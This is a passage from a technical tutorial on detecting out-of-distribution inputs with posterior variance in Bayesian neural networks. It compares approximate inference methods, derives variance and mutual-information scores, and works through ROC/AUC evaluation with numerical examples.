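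| One at 1, the other at −1 (unfamiliar) | $w_1 - w_2$ | 3.80 | 0.38 |

The best mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of only $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. A weight can't vary more than that without worsening the fit, because the other weight no longer moves to compensate. The exact posterior gives one input 19 times the variance of the other, but the approximation gives both the same variance.

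The always-black corner pixels are a more favourable case because the best mean-field approximation leaves their weights at the prior, as the exact posterior does. Bright corners should therefore still raise the variance.

### Dropout at test time

With dropout left on at prediction time, the user trains and stores only one network but has to run each input through it $M$ times, with different units switched off each time.

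If dropout with rate $p$ acts only on the last hidden layer, the variance of the output is

$$p(1-p)\sum_i u_i^2\, h_i(x)^2$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the output of hidden unit $i$ and $u_i$ is its weight. The training data affect this variance only through the trained weights. An unfamiliar input scores high if it activates heavily weighted units strongly, and low if it barely activates them. More data need not reduce the variance on familiar inputs either. With the dropout rate and weight penalty fixed, Osband and colleagues showed that duplicating the training data leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged.

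### Laplace approximation and SWAG

The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It fits a Gaussian around the trained weights, using the curvature of the log posterior to set the spread. Where a small change in the weights quickly spoils the fit, the Gaussian is narrow. For regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the usual covariance is

$$\Sigma = \Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{n} g(x_n)\,g(x_n)^{\top} + P\Big)^{-1}$$

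Here $g(x)$ lists how much the output changes with each weight, and $P$ is a diagonal matrix of one divided by each weight's prior variance. The user can draw weights from this Gaussian, or treat the network as linear in its weights near the trained solution and compute the variance directly:

$$v(x) = g(x)^{\top}\,\Sigma\, g(x)$$

The linear version needs no draws. Its variance is high when the output at $x$ depends on combinations of weights that barely affected the outputs on the training examples. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, found the linear version much better than sampling from the same Gaussian, which gave error bars too wide to include in their figure. Computing the curvature matrix takes one backward pass per training example, but the time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. For a million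 weights the matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, so users of large networks often restrict the method to the last layer or simplify the matrix.

SWAG (Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian) avoids the matrix inversion. It keeps training the network, saves the weights at intervals, and fits a Gaussian to the saved copies, with correlations in a small number of directions. This takes little more compute than ordinary training. The Gaussian's spread comes from how the weights move during training, which depends on the learning rate and batch size as well as the posterior. The weights on always-black pixels receive no gradient from the data, so they hardly move once training has settled. SWAG therefore gives almost no variance in directions where the exact posterior keeps the full prior variance.

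Both methods cover only the region around one solution. If other regions fit the training data equally well but give different answers on the shoe, the draws from these methods miss that disagreement.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble can cover several regions because its members start from different random weights and usually see the data in different orders. Training $K$ members takes $K$ times the compute of training one network, and storing them takes $K$ times the space. An ensemble typically has five to ten members, so the variance is a noisy estimate. If the outputs were Gaussian, the standard error of this estimate would be about 71% of the true variance with five members and 32% with twenty.

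Ordinary training fits the ensemble members to the data but doesn't make their spread match the posterior. Sommer and Rügamer note that an ensemble is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, adds that the score involves no comparison with the training inputs, so users have to test whether members disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

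Without a penalty on large weights, the weights on pixels that are black in every training image keep their random starting values, so ensemble members disagree somewhat on images with bright corners. Such a penalty would remove this disagreement. Starting every member from the same pre-trained network can remove the benefit of using an ensemble. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles of fine-tuned language models were no more accurate than single models, and they suspect that all the members ended up in the same region of weight space.

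### Comparing the approximations with HMC

Izmailov and colleagues used their HMC samples to judge methods that need less computation on CIFAR-10, measuring agreement and total variation. Agreement is the share of images on which a method and HMC favour the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images, so lower values mean the method is closer to HMC.

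| Method | Agreement, ordinary images | Total variation, ordinary | Agreement, corrupted images | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| One trained network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

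The ensemble matched HMC about as closely as SGLD did and more closely than mean-field inference did, even though many researchers don't consider ensembles Bayesian. Seligmann and colleagues compared more methods against the same HMC draws. On corrupted images, SWAG and dropout came closer to HMC than a deep ensemble did, and an ensemble of SWAG models came closer still. A last-layer Laplace approximation barely improved on a single network. They also mention criticism that the HMC chains differ too much from each other to represent the true posterior.

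These comparisons use averaged predictions, which can match when the variances differ. The scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9 and the strange image described earlier had the same average prediction but very different variances. The table is therefore only indirect evidence of how well each method would work in a variance-based detector.

### Temperature

Some practitioners sharpen the posterior deliberately. With temperature $T$, they sample from

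$$p_T(w \mid D) \;\propto\; \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

$T = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior, and $T$ below 1 gives a "cold" posterior, concentrated on the most probable weights. For a Gaussian posterior, the temperature multiplies the variance of the weights, so $T = 0.1$ makes it ten times smaller. If the output is also linear in the weights, its variance shrinks by the same factor at every input, so the inputs keep the same ranking, although the threshold has to change.

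If the posterior has several peaks, however, lowering $T$ can move inputs on which the peaks disagree down the ranking. Suppose two equally wide peaks hold 60% and 40% of the probability and give opposite answers on the shoe. At $T = 0.1$ the larger peak holds about 98%, and the variance between the two answers falls from 0.24 to about 0.02.

Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that Bayesian networks needed cold posteriors to predict well. Izmailov and colleagues traced most of this effect to data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of training images. The effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off. On a collection of film reviews, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy of the temperatures they tried. Augmentation arguably increases the amount of data, which would justify a somewhat narrower posterior.

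They found that cooling made predictions more robust to noisy test images, but it may do so by removing disagreement between samples that a detector could use.

### The missing variance between two clusters

A detector should be able to flag an input that lies between two groups of training inputs. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that two of these approximations can't always do this, however well the user trains them.

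Their theorem on mean-field inference concerns a fully connected network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. All the weights and biases have independent Gaussian distributions. Let $r$ lie on the straight line between two inputs $p$ and $q$, and suppose one of these conditions holds:

- The line passes through the origin, and $r$ is closer to the origin than both $p$ and $q$ are.
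- The line is parallel to one of the input axes and crosses the plane where that input is zero, and $r$ is closer to that plane than both $p$ and $q$ are.

Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$$

If the input has one dimension and the variance is 0.01 at each of two clusters, at −1 and 1, then the variance anywhere between them is at most 0.02. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel and a length scale of 0.3 would have a variance of about 1.00 midway between the clusters.

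For dropout the result is stronger. If dropout leaves the inputs alone, the variance is a convex function of the input, so along any line it never exceeds the larger of the values at the two ends. The proof is short. The first-layer weights are fixed and the output weights $w_i$ vary independently, so

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\psi\big(a_i(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b]$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, $\psi$ is the ReLU function and $b$ is the output bias. Each squared term is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a square on the other, which makes it convex. A sum of convex functions with positive coefficients is also convex, so it can't have a hump in the middle. Correlated output weights would add terms that can be negative, and these make a hump possible.

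In mean-field inference the first-layer weights vary too. This adds a second source of variance that isn't convex, so the bound is the sum of the two end values rather than the larger of them. In both cases the limit comes from the family of distributions, so a different prior or a better optimiser can't remove it.

The exact posterior doesn't have this defect, at least in the cases they tested. They trained networks with 50 hidden units on two clusters in a two-dimensional input space. HMC and the Gaussian process for an infinitely wide network gave almost identical results, with much higher variance between the clusters than at them. With mean-field inference and dropout, the variance was no higher between the clusters than at the data.

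### Do deeper networks escape?

Foong and colleagues also proved that a second hidden layer can remove the restriction. If the network is wide enough, a mean-field or dropout distribution can match any continuous mean and any continuous, non-negative variance on a bounded region. In the mean-field case, one unit in the second hidden layer produces the desired mean and another produces the desired standard deviation. The output weight on the standard-deviation unit has mean 0 and variance 1, so the network's output has that standard deviation across samples.

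This shows that a good approximation exists, but training may not find it. In their experiments, the standard deviation in the gap between the clusters was often about ten times too small, and adding layers didn't help. When they started from a mean-field distribution that already had high variance in the gap, further training removed it, so at least part of the problem is the training objective.

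Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, accept the theorem but think that mean-field inference suits large, deep networks. They point out that the theorem covers only certain lines, so it may no longer apply to a gap once the data is moved or rotated. It is also much weaker in high dimensions. For a general point inside a ten-dimensional box, the bound is the sum of the variances at 1,024 corners. The theorem bounds the variance of a network's numerical outputs, but not the variance of a classifier's final decisions.

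They also proved that a wide enough mean-field network with two hidden layers can approximate the whole predictive distribution at an input, not only its mean and variance. They acknowledge that variational training might still not find that approximation.

Their experiments give the reply some support. Using HMC on networks with about 1,000 weights, they found that ignoring correlations distorted the posterior badly in shallow networks and much less in deeper ones. The deepest ReLU networks are weak evidence, though, because the accuracy of the HMC draws fell from 99% with one hidden layer to 75% with ten. On colour photographs in 100 classes, SWAG predicted equally well with and without correlations. That result concerns predictions on ordinary test images, so ignoring correlations could still reduce the detector's variance on other inputs.

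They also tested the gap directly. A mean-field network with three hidden layers had higher variance between two clusters than at the clusters themselves, though the variance in the gap was lower than with HMC. This was a single run at a temperature of 65, chosen from a range of 0.1 to 100. If the temperature has its usual meaning, the posterior at 65 is much broader than the Bayesian one. The run shows that a deep mean-field network can have high variance in a gap, but it is weak evidence of what standard training will produce.

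In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), Farquhar examined the HMC draws from Izmailov and colleagues' larger networks. The correlations between weights were mostly small, though stronger in the middle and later layers of the image classifiers. Many small correlations can still have a large combined effect on an output's variance. If an output is the sum of 1,000 weights with equal variances and every pair has a correlation of −0.0009, its variance is about a tenth of what it would be with independent weights. The few hundred draws available per chain are too few to detect a correlation that small.

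The case against mean-field inference is therefore strong for small networks with few inputs. Neither the theorem nor good predictions on ordinary test images settles much about how it behaves in large image classifiers. An experiment by Foong and colleagues suggests that the problem extends beyond two dimensions. They repeatedly added the highest-variance example to the training set, using ship-engine data with 14 inputs. With the Gaussian process, the final error was about a third of the error from choosing examples at random. With mean-field inference in a network with one hidden layer, it was about six times the error from random choice, because the method never chose examples from many of the clusters, including all those nearest the origin. With four hidden layers, mean-field inference did no better than random choice.

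### Checks that reveal a bad sampler

A sampler can predict well and still sample the posterior poorly. In *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026), four chains of one sampler agreed, with $\hat R$ at most 1.04, and the test error was already close to its final value. Yet the draws were so correlated that they were equivalent to only 70 to 170 independent ones. Chains of another sampler stayed near the trained networks they started from. Users should therefore start the chains in different places and check both $\hat R$ and the effective number of independent draws, computed on the outputs for some unfamiliar inputs.

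A one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data can show, with little computation, whether an approximation distorts the variance. Foong, Li and colleagues used two separated clusters of points from a noisy sine wave and a network with 50 hidden units. HMC and the linearized Laplace approximation had low variance at the clusters and higher variance between them. Mean-field inference had similar variance in both places. Variational inference that included all correlations also had higher variance between the clusters, but it was slightly too uncertain at the data.

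The same test can show how many correlations an approximation needs to keep. *Martingale Posterior Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making* (2025) compares two methods that update a network one observation at a time and store correlations in a limited number of directions. One needed far more directions than the other for its variance to rise properly in the gap.

A similar check works on real data. Foong, Li and colleagues sorted the examples in each dataset by one input, held out the middle third for testing and trained on the rest. On two of the datasets, mean-field inference made confident but badly wrong predictions, although it had done well on random splits of the same data.

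The exact posterior variance doesn't always rise in the gap between training points. For a straight line with an intercept, it is lowest between the two training points, so a sampler that showed a rise there would be wrong. The check should compare the sampler with an exact calculation or a long HMC run that uses the same prior and noise level. A simpler test is to remove all the training data. The posterior is then the prior, so the variance of the draws at any input should match that of networks sampled directly from the prior.

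## Turning the draws into one score per input

The detector compares a single number with a threshold, so each input's many outputs must be reduced to one score, whichever sampler supplies the draws. For regression, the score is $s^2(x)$, the sample variance of the network's predicted mean $f(x; w)$ over the $M$ draws from the five-step procedure. The formula divides by $M-1$ to correct for measuring the spread around the sample mean. Dividing by $M$ instead would lower every score by the same factor and leave the ranking of inputs unchanged.

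Many regression networks also predict the noise variance of the label, $\sigma^2(x; w)$. The law of total variance then splits the variance of the label into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\sigma^2(x; w)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_w\big[f(x; w)\big]$$

The score should include only the variance across draws. Suppose a familiar input has a noise variance of 4 and a variance across draws of 0.01, while an unfamiliar input has a noise variance of 0.1 and a variance across draws of 1. The totals are 4.01 and 1.1, so a detector that used the total would wrongly rank the familiar input as the more unusual of the two.

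The score also leaves out any bias that the draws share. Wizgall and colleagues compared 17 methods with known posteriors and found that most tracked the posterior variance more closely than the expected error, which includes that bias.

If a network predicts several quantities, such as a temperature in degrees and a pressure in pascals, adding their variances would let the pressure dominate because of its units. Dividing each output by the standard deviation of its training labels avoids this.

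### Why the variance of the weights won't do

The variance of the weights is the same for every input, so it can't rank inputs. It also includes differences between draws that don't affect any output.

Suppose a network has one input and two hidden ReLU units. In one draw, the first unit has input weight 1 and output weight 3, and the second has input weight −2 and output weight 1. Another draw has the same two units in the opposite order. The first unit's input weight has a sample variance of 4.5 across the two draws, but the output variance is zero at every input because both draws compute the same function. With 50 hidden units, there are about $3 \times 10^{64}$ orderings.

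A network with more units than it needs can also split the work of one unit between several. A unit whose input and output weights are both 2 contributes four times its input when the input is positive. Two units with all four weights equal to $\sqrt{2}$ together contribute the same amount. The squared weights add up to 8 in both cases, so a Gaussian prior doesn't favour either version. Rügamer (2026) analysed this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*. Even with unlimited data, the weights can remain undetermined while the output variance falls to zero.

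That result assumes that the data eventually determine the function throughout the region of interest. MNIST can't determine it for images with bright corners, so the output variance on those images can persist.

Rügamer concludes that output variance measures only part of epistemic uncertainty because it leaves out what remains unknown about the weights. This omission is an advantage for OOD detection.

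### The variance of a classifier's probabilities

A classifier has one probability per class. The earlier shoe example used only the probability of an 8, which would miss a shoe that half the draws call a 3 and half call a 5. Averaging the variance over all $C$ classes fixes this:

$$s_{\text{class}}^2(x) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_{mc} - \bar p_c\big)^2$$

Here $p_{mc}$ is the probability that draw $m$ gives to class $c$, and $\bar p_c$ is its average over draws. *Adversarial Distillation of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Wang, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) adds the variances over classes instead of averaging them. For a given classifier, this multiplies every score by $C$, which changes the threshold but not the ranking.

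Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, write each class's variance as the mean of the squared probabilities minus the square of their mean. A program can compute this from two running totals per class, discarding each draw's output after adding it. However, rounding can erase the variance when the two terms are nearly equal. For a familiar input with a mean of 0.95, they might be 0.9027 and 0.9025. Many networks run in 16-bit arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers of this size are about 0.0005 apart, so the difference could be lost. The totals should therefore use higher precision.

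### Three inputs with five draws each

Suppose a classifier separates 4s from 9s, and five posterior draws give these probabilities of a 4:

| Input | Five draws | Mean | Sample variance | Entropy of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.94, 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.00025 | 0.199 |
| Ambiguous | 0.50, 0.52, 0.49, 0.51, 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.00025 | 0.693 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.99, 0.10, 0.85, 0.30, 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.145 | 0.673 |

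With two classes, the probability of a 9 is one minus the probability of a 4, so both have the same variance. The variance averaged over the classes therefore equals the variance in the table, which is 580 times higher for the unfamiliar input than for the other two.

The last column is the predictive entropy, $-\sum_c \bar p_c \ln \bar p_c$, which depends only on the averaged prediction. It is highest for the ambiguous input, where the draws agree almost perfectly but their average is exactly 0.5. Any threshold that catches the unfamiliar input therefore also flags the ambiguous one. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) gives a similar example of a digit that could be a 1 or a 7.

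This matters most when the training data contain many such digits. Dirty-MNIST, a dataset from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), is half ordinary digits and half generated ambiguous ones. In *Logit Disagreement*, Raina (2025) uses it to show that ordinary networks' entropies for these digits overlap heavily with their entropies for pictures of clothing. On cleaner datasets, entropy can still be the better detector.

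A single network's entropy is even less dependable. In the example, the five draws have entropies between 0.06 and 0.61 on the unfamiliar input, so the result depends on which network the user trained. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* describes the same inconsistency in single networks on inputs where the members of an ensemble would disagree strongly.

Variance can miss unfamiliar inputs that entropy would flag. If every draw gave an unfamiliar image a probability near 0.5, the outputs would resemble those for the ambiguous digit, and the variance would be low. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that members of an ensemble can differ strongly only if they are individually confident. They think this explains why disagreement worked poorly in their tests on photographs. Variance therefore separates ambiguity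 from novelty only when the draws give confident but different predictions on novel inputs.

### Probabilities or logits

A classifier's last layer produces one unrestricted number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. With two classes, the result depends only on the difference between the logits, $z$:

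$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. The two variances are therefore related by

$$\mathrm{Var}[p] \approx \big(\bar p(1-\bar p)\big)^2\,\mathrm{Var}[z]$$

The factor in front is 0.0625 at $\bar p = 0.5$ but only about 0.0001 at $\bar p = 0.99$. The approximation fails for larger changes, but Toure and Stephens (2026) note in *Not Just How Much, But Where* that the variance of a probability still can't exceed $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, however much the logits vary.

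Suppose two draws give logit differences $z$ of −2 and 2 on one image, and 4 and 8 on another. The sample variance of $z$ is 8 for both images. The first pair gives probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, with a variance of 0.29. The second gives 0.982 and 0.9997, with a variance of 0.00016, nearly 1,900 times lower. If the second image is unfamiliar, a detector that uses the variance of the probabilities will probably miss it.

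Logits avoid the squeeze but can exaggerate differences that hardly matter. In the three-input example, the variance of $z$ is about 0.12 for the familiar input, 0.004 for the ambiguous one and 6.8 for the unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar input still scores highest, but the familiar input's score is now about 30 times as high as the ambiguous one's. A clear digit can get a high score simply because the draws differ in how close to certainty they are.

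When a model has a separate logit for each class, the variance of the logits can also include differences between draws that don't affect the predictions. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the training labels don't directly constrain this shared shift. For example, draws with logits (5, 2) and (8, 5) make identical predictions, yet each logit has a sample variance of 4.5. Subtracting each draw's average logit before computing the variance removes the shift.

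Raina takes the top class in the averaged prediction, collects that class's logit from 500 draws and measures how much the values vary. One version of this measure is the standard deviation of the values' logarithms. In Raina's tests, this version detected OOD images about as well as mutual information did, and often better.

It is hard to say how much of that improvement comes from disagreement between draws. When the spread is small, the standard deviation of the logarithms is roughly the standard deviation of the logits divided by their mean. An input can therefore score high because its top logits are low, even if they vary no more than usual. Low top logits are already a known sign of OOD inputs. Logarithms also require positive numbers, so Raina replaces negative logits with a tiny constant, such as $10^{-15}$. If 499 draws have a logit of 5 and one has a negative logit, that one draw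 raises the score from 0 to about 1.6. Raina regards negative top logits as outliers, but it is worth checking how often they occur.

Raina and Schmah also found that scores based on logits tended to beat those based on probabilities when training sets were small. Their Bayesian logit scores average the logits over the draws, so this result doesn't show that the variance of logits is the better measure of disagreement.

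### How variance relates to mutual information

Mutual information, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the draws, is approximately a weighted sum of variances when the disagreements are small. The derivation expands each draw's entropy around the mean prediction. The entropy $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$ has first derivative $-1 - \ln p_c$ and second derivative $-1/p_c$ for each class, with no terms that mix classes. To second order,

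$$H(p_m) \approx H(\bar p) - \sum_c (1 + \ln \bar p_c)(p_{mc} - \bar p_c) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \frac{(p_{mc} - \bar p_c)^2}{\bar p_c}$$

Averaging over the draws removes the middle term, because deviations from the mean average to zero. Subtracting the result from $H(\bar p)$ leaves

$$\text{mutual information} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_c]}{\bar p_c}$$

Toure and Stephens use this form to find which classes the draws disagree about. With two classes it simplifies to $\mathrm{Var}[p]/\big(2\bar p(1-\bar p)\big)$. For the three inputs it gives:

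| Input | Sample variance | Approximate mutual information | Exact value for the five draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.00025 | 0.0026 | 0.0022 |
| Ambiguous | 0.00025 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.145 | 0.302 | 0.280 |

Part of the gap between the last two columns comes from the divisor. The exact calculation treats the five draws as the whole posterior, which corresponds to dividing by 5 instead of 4. With that divisor, the approximation gives 0.0021, 0.0004 and 0.242, so it is close for the first two inputs and about 14% too low for the unfamiliar one.

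Both scores rank the unfamiliar input far above the other two. They differ on those two because mutual information gives more weight to variance near 0 and 1. In terms of logits, the variance of a probability contains the factor $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ twice. Mutual information roughly divides the variance by this factor once, which reduces the squeeze but doesn't remove it. Between the pair with logit differences of −2 and 2 and the pair with 4 and 8, the variance differs by a factor of about 1,900 and the exact mutual information by about 60. Mutual information also can't exceed the predictive entropy, as Smith and Gal note, so an input with a very confident average prediction always scores low.

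Smith and Gal had earlier derived a simpler approximation, in which mutual information is roughly the unweighted sum of the class variances. They expanded the logarithm around a probability of 1 and kept only the first term. With a divisor of 5, their approximation matches the exact value for the ambiguous input but is only about a fifth of it for the familiar one. This approximation explains why the two scores often behave alike, but it shouldn't be used to convert one into the other.

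The weighted version can fail too, mainly when a few draws give high probability to a class that the rest consider unlikely. If nine draws give a class a probability of 0.01 and a tenth gives it 0.91, the approximation is 0.45, but the exact value is 0.24. Toure and Stephens propose a check based on the third central moment $m_{3,c}$, the average cubed deviation from the mean:

$$\rho_c = \frac{|m_{3,c}|}{3\,\bar p_c\,\mathrm{Var}[p_c]}$$

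They treat values of $\rho_c$ above 0.3 as a warning. In the failing example, $\rho_c$ is about 2.2 for the unlikely class, while for the unfamiliar input in the table it is below 0.1 for both classes. Across 7,948 retinal images, the approximate and exact scores gave nearly the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.998. With 100 classes the approximation was less accurate, at 1.17 times the exact value in one type of network and 1.89 times in another. If only mutual information is needed, the exact formula is just as easy to compute and uses the same draws.

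Posterior variance is the expected excess squared error of the averaged prediction, and mutual information is the same prediction's expected excess log loss, where log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) extends this to other losses. For example, a loss that counts only wrong classifications gives a score of zero whenever all the draws favour the same class. That score would miss the clear disagreement between a draw that gives the class a probability of 0.99 and one that gives it 0.55.

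### How many draws the variance needs

As with small ensembles, a variance computed from a few draws is noisy, but the error shrinks predictably as the number of draws grows. If the outputs at an input are independent and Gaussian with true variance $v$, then $(M-1)s^2/v$ has a chi-squared distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom. Its mean is $M-1$ and its variance is $2(M-1)$, so the standard error of $s^2$, as a share of the true variance, is

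$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}}$$

| Draws | Relative standard error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 500 | 6% |

Halving the error in the variance estimate takes about four times as many draws. With 10 draws, 95% of estimates fall between 0.30 and 2.11 times the true variance. With 100 draws, the range is 0.74 to 1.30.

Sampling error in the variance estimates matters more when the true variances are close. An input with a variance of 0.145 will almost always score above one with 0.00025, even with five draws. But if two inputs have true variances of 1 and 1.5 and the estimates are independent, they will be ranked in the wrong order about 28% of the time with 10 draws and about 2% with 100. Such mistakes usually lower the detector's AUC. They can be less common when the same networks score every input, because the estimation errors are then partly shared.

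The Gaussian formula can be badly wrong for a classifier. If half the posterior gives a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.01, the relative error in the estimated variance with 10 draws is only about 15%, because any reasonably even split gives nearly the same variance. Rare disagreement is much harder to measure. If 1% of the posterior gives a different answer and the rest agree exactly, 10 draws have a 90% chance of including none of that 1%, and the estimated variance is then zero. With 100 draws, the chance is still 37%.

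All these figures assume independent draws. For a Markov chain, $M$ should be the effective number of independent draws.

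## Scoring the detector with a ROC curve and choosing a threshold

Once every input has a score, a labelled test can show how well the scores separate OOD inputs from in-distribution ones.

### Assembling the test

The labels, 0 for in-distribution inputs and 1 for OOD ones, indicate only where each input came from and are never given to the networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) describes the usual set-up. The tester picks two datasets with no classes in common, trains on part of one, and tests on the rest of it together with the other dataset. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same protocol to ensembles and approximate posterior draws, with variance across the draws as one of its scores.

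The in-distribution test inputs have to be held out from training, because posterior variance tends to be lowest at the training inputs. A test that reused training inputs could give a high AUC just because the detector separates training inputs from unseen ones.

The test inputs also shouldn't influence any choice about the detector, such as the temperature, the dropout rate or whether to use probabilities or logits. A developer who wants OOD examples to make those choices needs a separate OOD dataset that isn't used in the final test. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) recommends this for the threshold, and it makes as much sense for the other settings.

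A score can also separate the two groups for an irrelevant reason. In tests of systems that act over time, an anomaly often begins partway through a run, so a score that simply rises with time will be higher after the anomaly than before it. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) therefore compares clean and anomalous runs at the same point in the run, and one of its detectors had an overall AUC of only 0.54 under that comparison. The equivalent mistake with images would be to enlarge only the OOD ones.

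Wrong labels limit the AUC a detector can reach. If a tenth of the images labeled OOD are actually in-distribution, even a perfect detector can do no better than chance on that tenth, so its expected AUC is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$.

### A curve from nine inputs

Suppose the test has five in-distribution inputs, with variances 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.20, and four OOD inputs, with variances 0.04, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30. The true-positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags. Both rise as the threshold falls:

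| Flag variances of at least | OOD inputs flagged | True-positive rate | In-distribution inputs flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.15 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.04 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |
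| 0.03 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 0.02 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 5 of 5 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. Here the curve is a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve goes up by a quarter each time the threshold passes an OOD input and right by a fifth each time it passes an in-distribution input.

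The area under the staircase is the sum of three rectangles. The curve is at height 0.25 for a width of 0.2, at 0.75 for another 0.2, and at 1 for the remaining 0.6:

$$0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.60 = 0.80$$

### The same number from counting pairs

The AUC also equals the fraction of pairs of one OOD input and one in-distribution input in which the OOD input has the higher variance. Here, four OOD inputs and five in-distribution inputs make 20 pairs. The OOD variance of 0.04 exceeds three of the five in-distribution variances, 0.10 and 0.15 each exceed four, and 0.30 exceeds all five. The OOD input therefore has the higher variance in 16 of the 20 pairs, which again gives an AUC of 0.80.

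The area under the curve must equal the share of pairs ranked correctly. Each step to the right belongs to one in-distribution input, and the height of the curve at that step is the share of OOD inputs that score above it. The area is the average of those shares over all the in-distribution inputs. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists, who were using ROC curves to compare imaging methods. They stressed that the equivalence needs no assumption about the shape of either group's distribution.

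Statisticians call the count of 16 the Mann–Whitney statistic, $U$. With 10,000 inputs of each kind there would be 100 million pairs, but sorting gives the same count much faster. If $R$ is the sum of the OOD inputs' ranks, with rank 1 for the lowest score, and $n_1$ is their number, then

$$U = R - \frac{n_1(n_1+1)}{2}$$

The OOD inputs here have ranks 4, 6, 7 and 9, so $U = 26 - 10 = 16$.

A tied pair counts as half. If the OOD input with variance 0.04 had a variance of 0.05 instead, it would tie with one in-distribution input, and the AUC would be 16.5/20, or 0.825. On the curve, a tie produces a diagonal segment. Ties are rare for a continuous score, but many inputs can have a variance of exactly zero when there are few draws or the arithmetic has low precision. If every score were zero, the AUC would be 0.5, the correct value for a useless detector. A program that broke ties by the order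 of the inputs in the file could report an AUC of 1 for the same scores.

An AUC below 0.5 means that the OOD inputs tend to have the lower variance, unless someone swapped the labels. For example, the straight line through the origin, with training inputs at 1 and −1, gives an AUC of 0 if the only OOD inputs are at 0. Reversing the score would turn an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7, but that uses the test labels to design the detector, and the reversal may not work for other OOD inputs. In benchmark results from Novello and colleagues, a score based on one network's internal features had an AUC of 0.59 on near-OOD images and 0.39 on far-OOD images, so either direction would have been wrong for one of the two sets.

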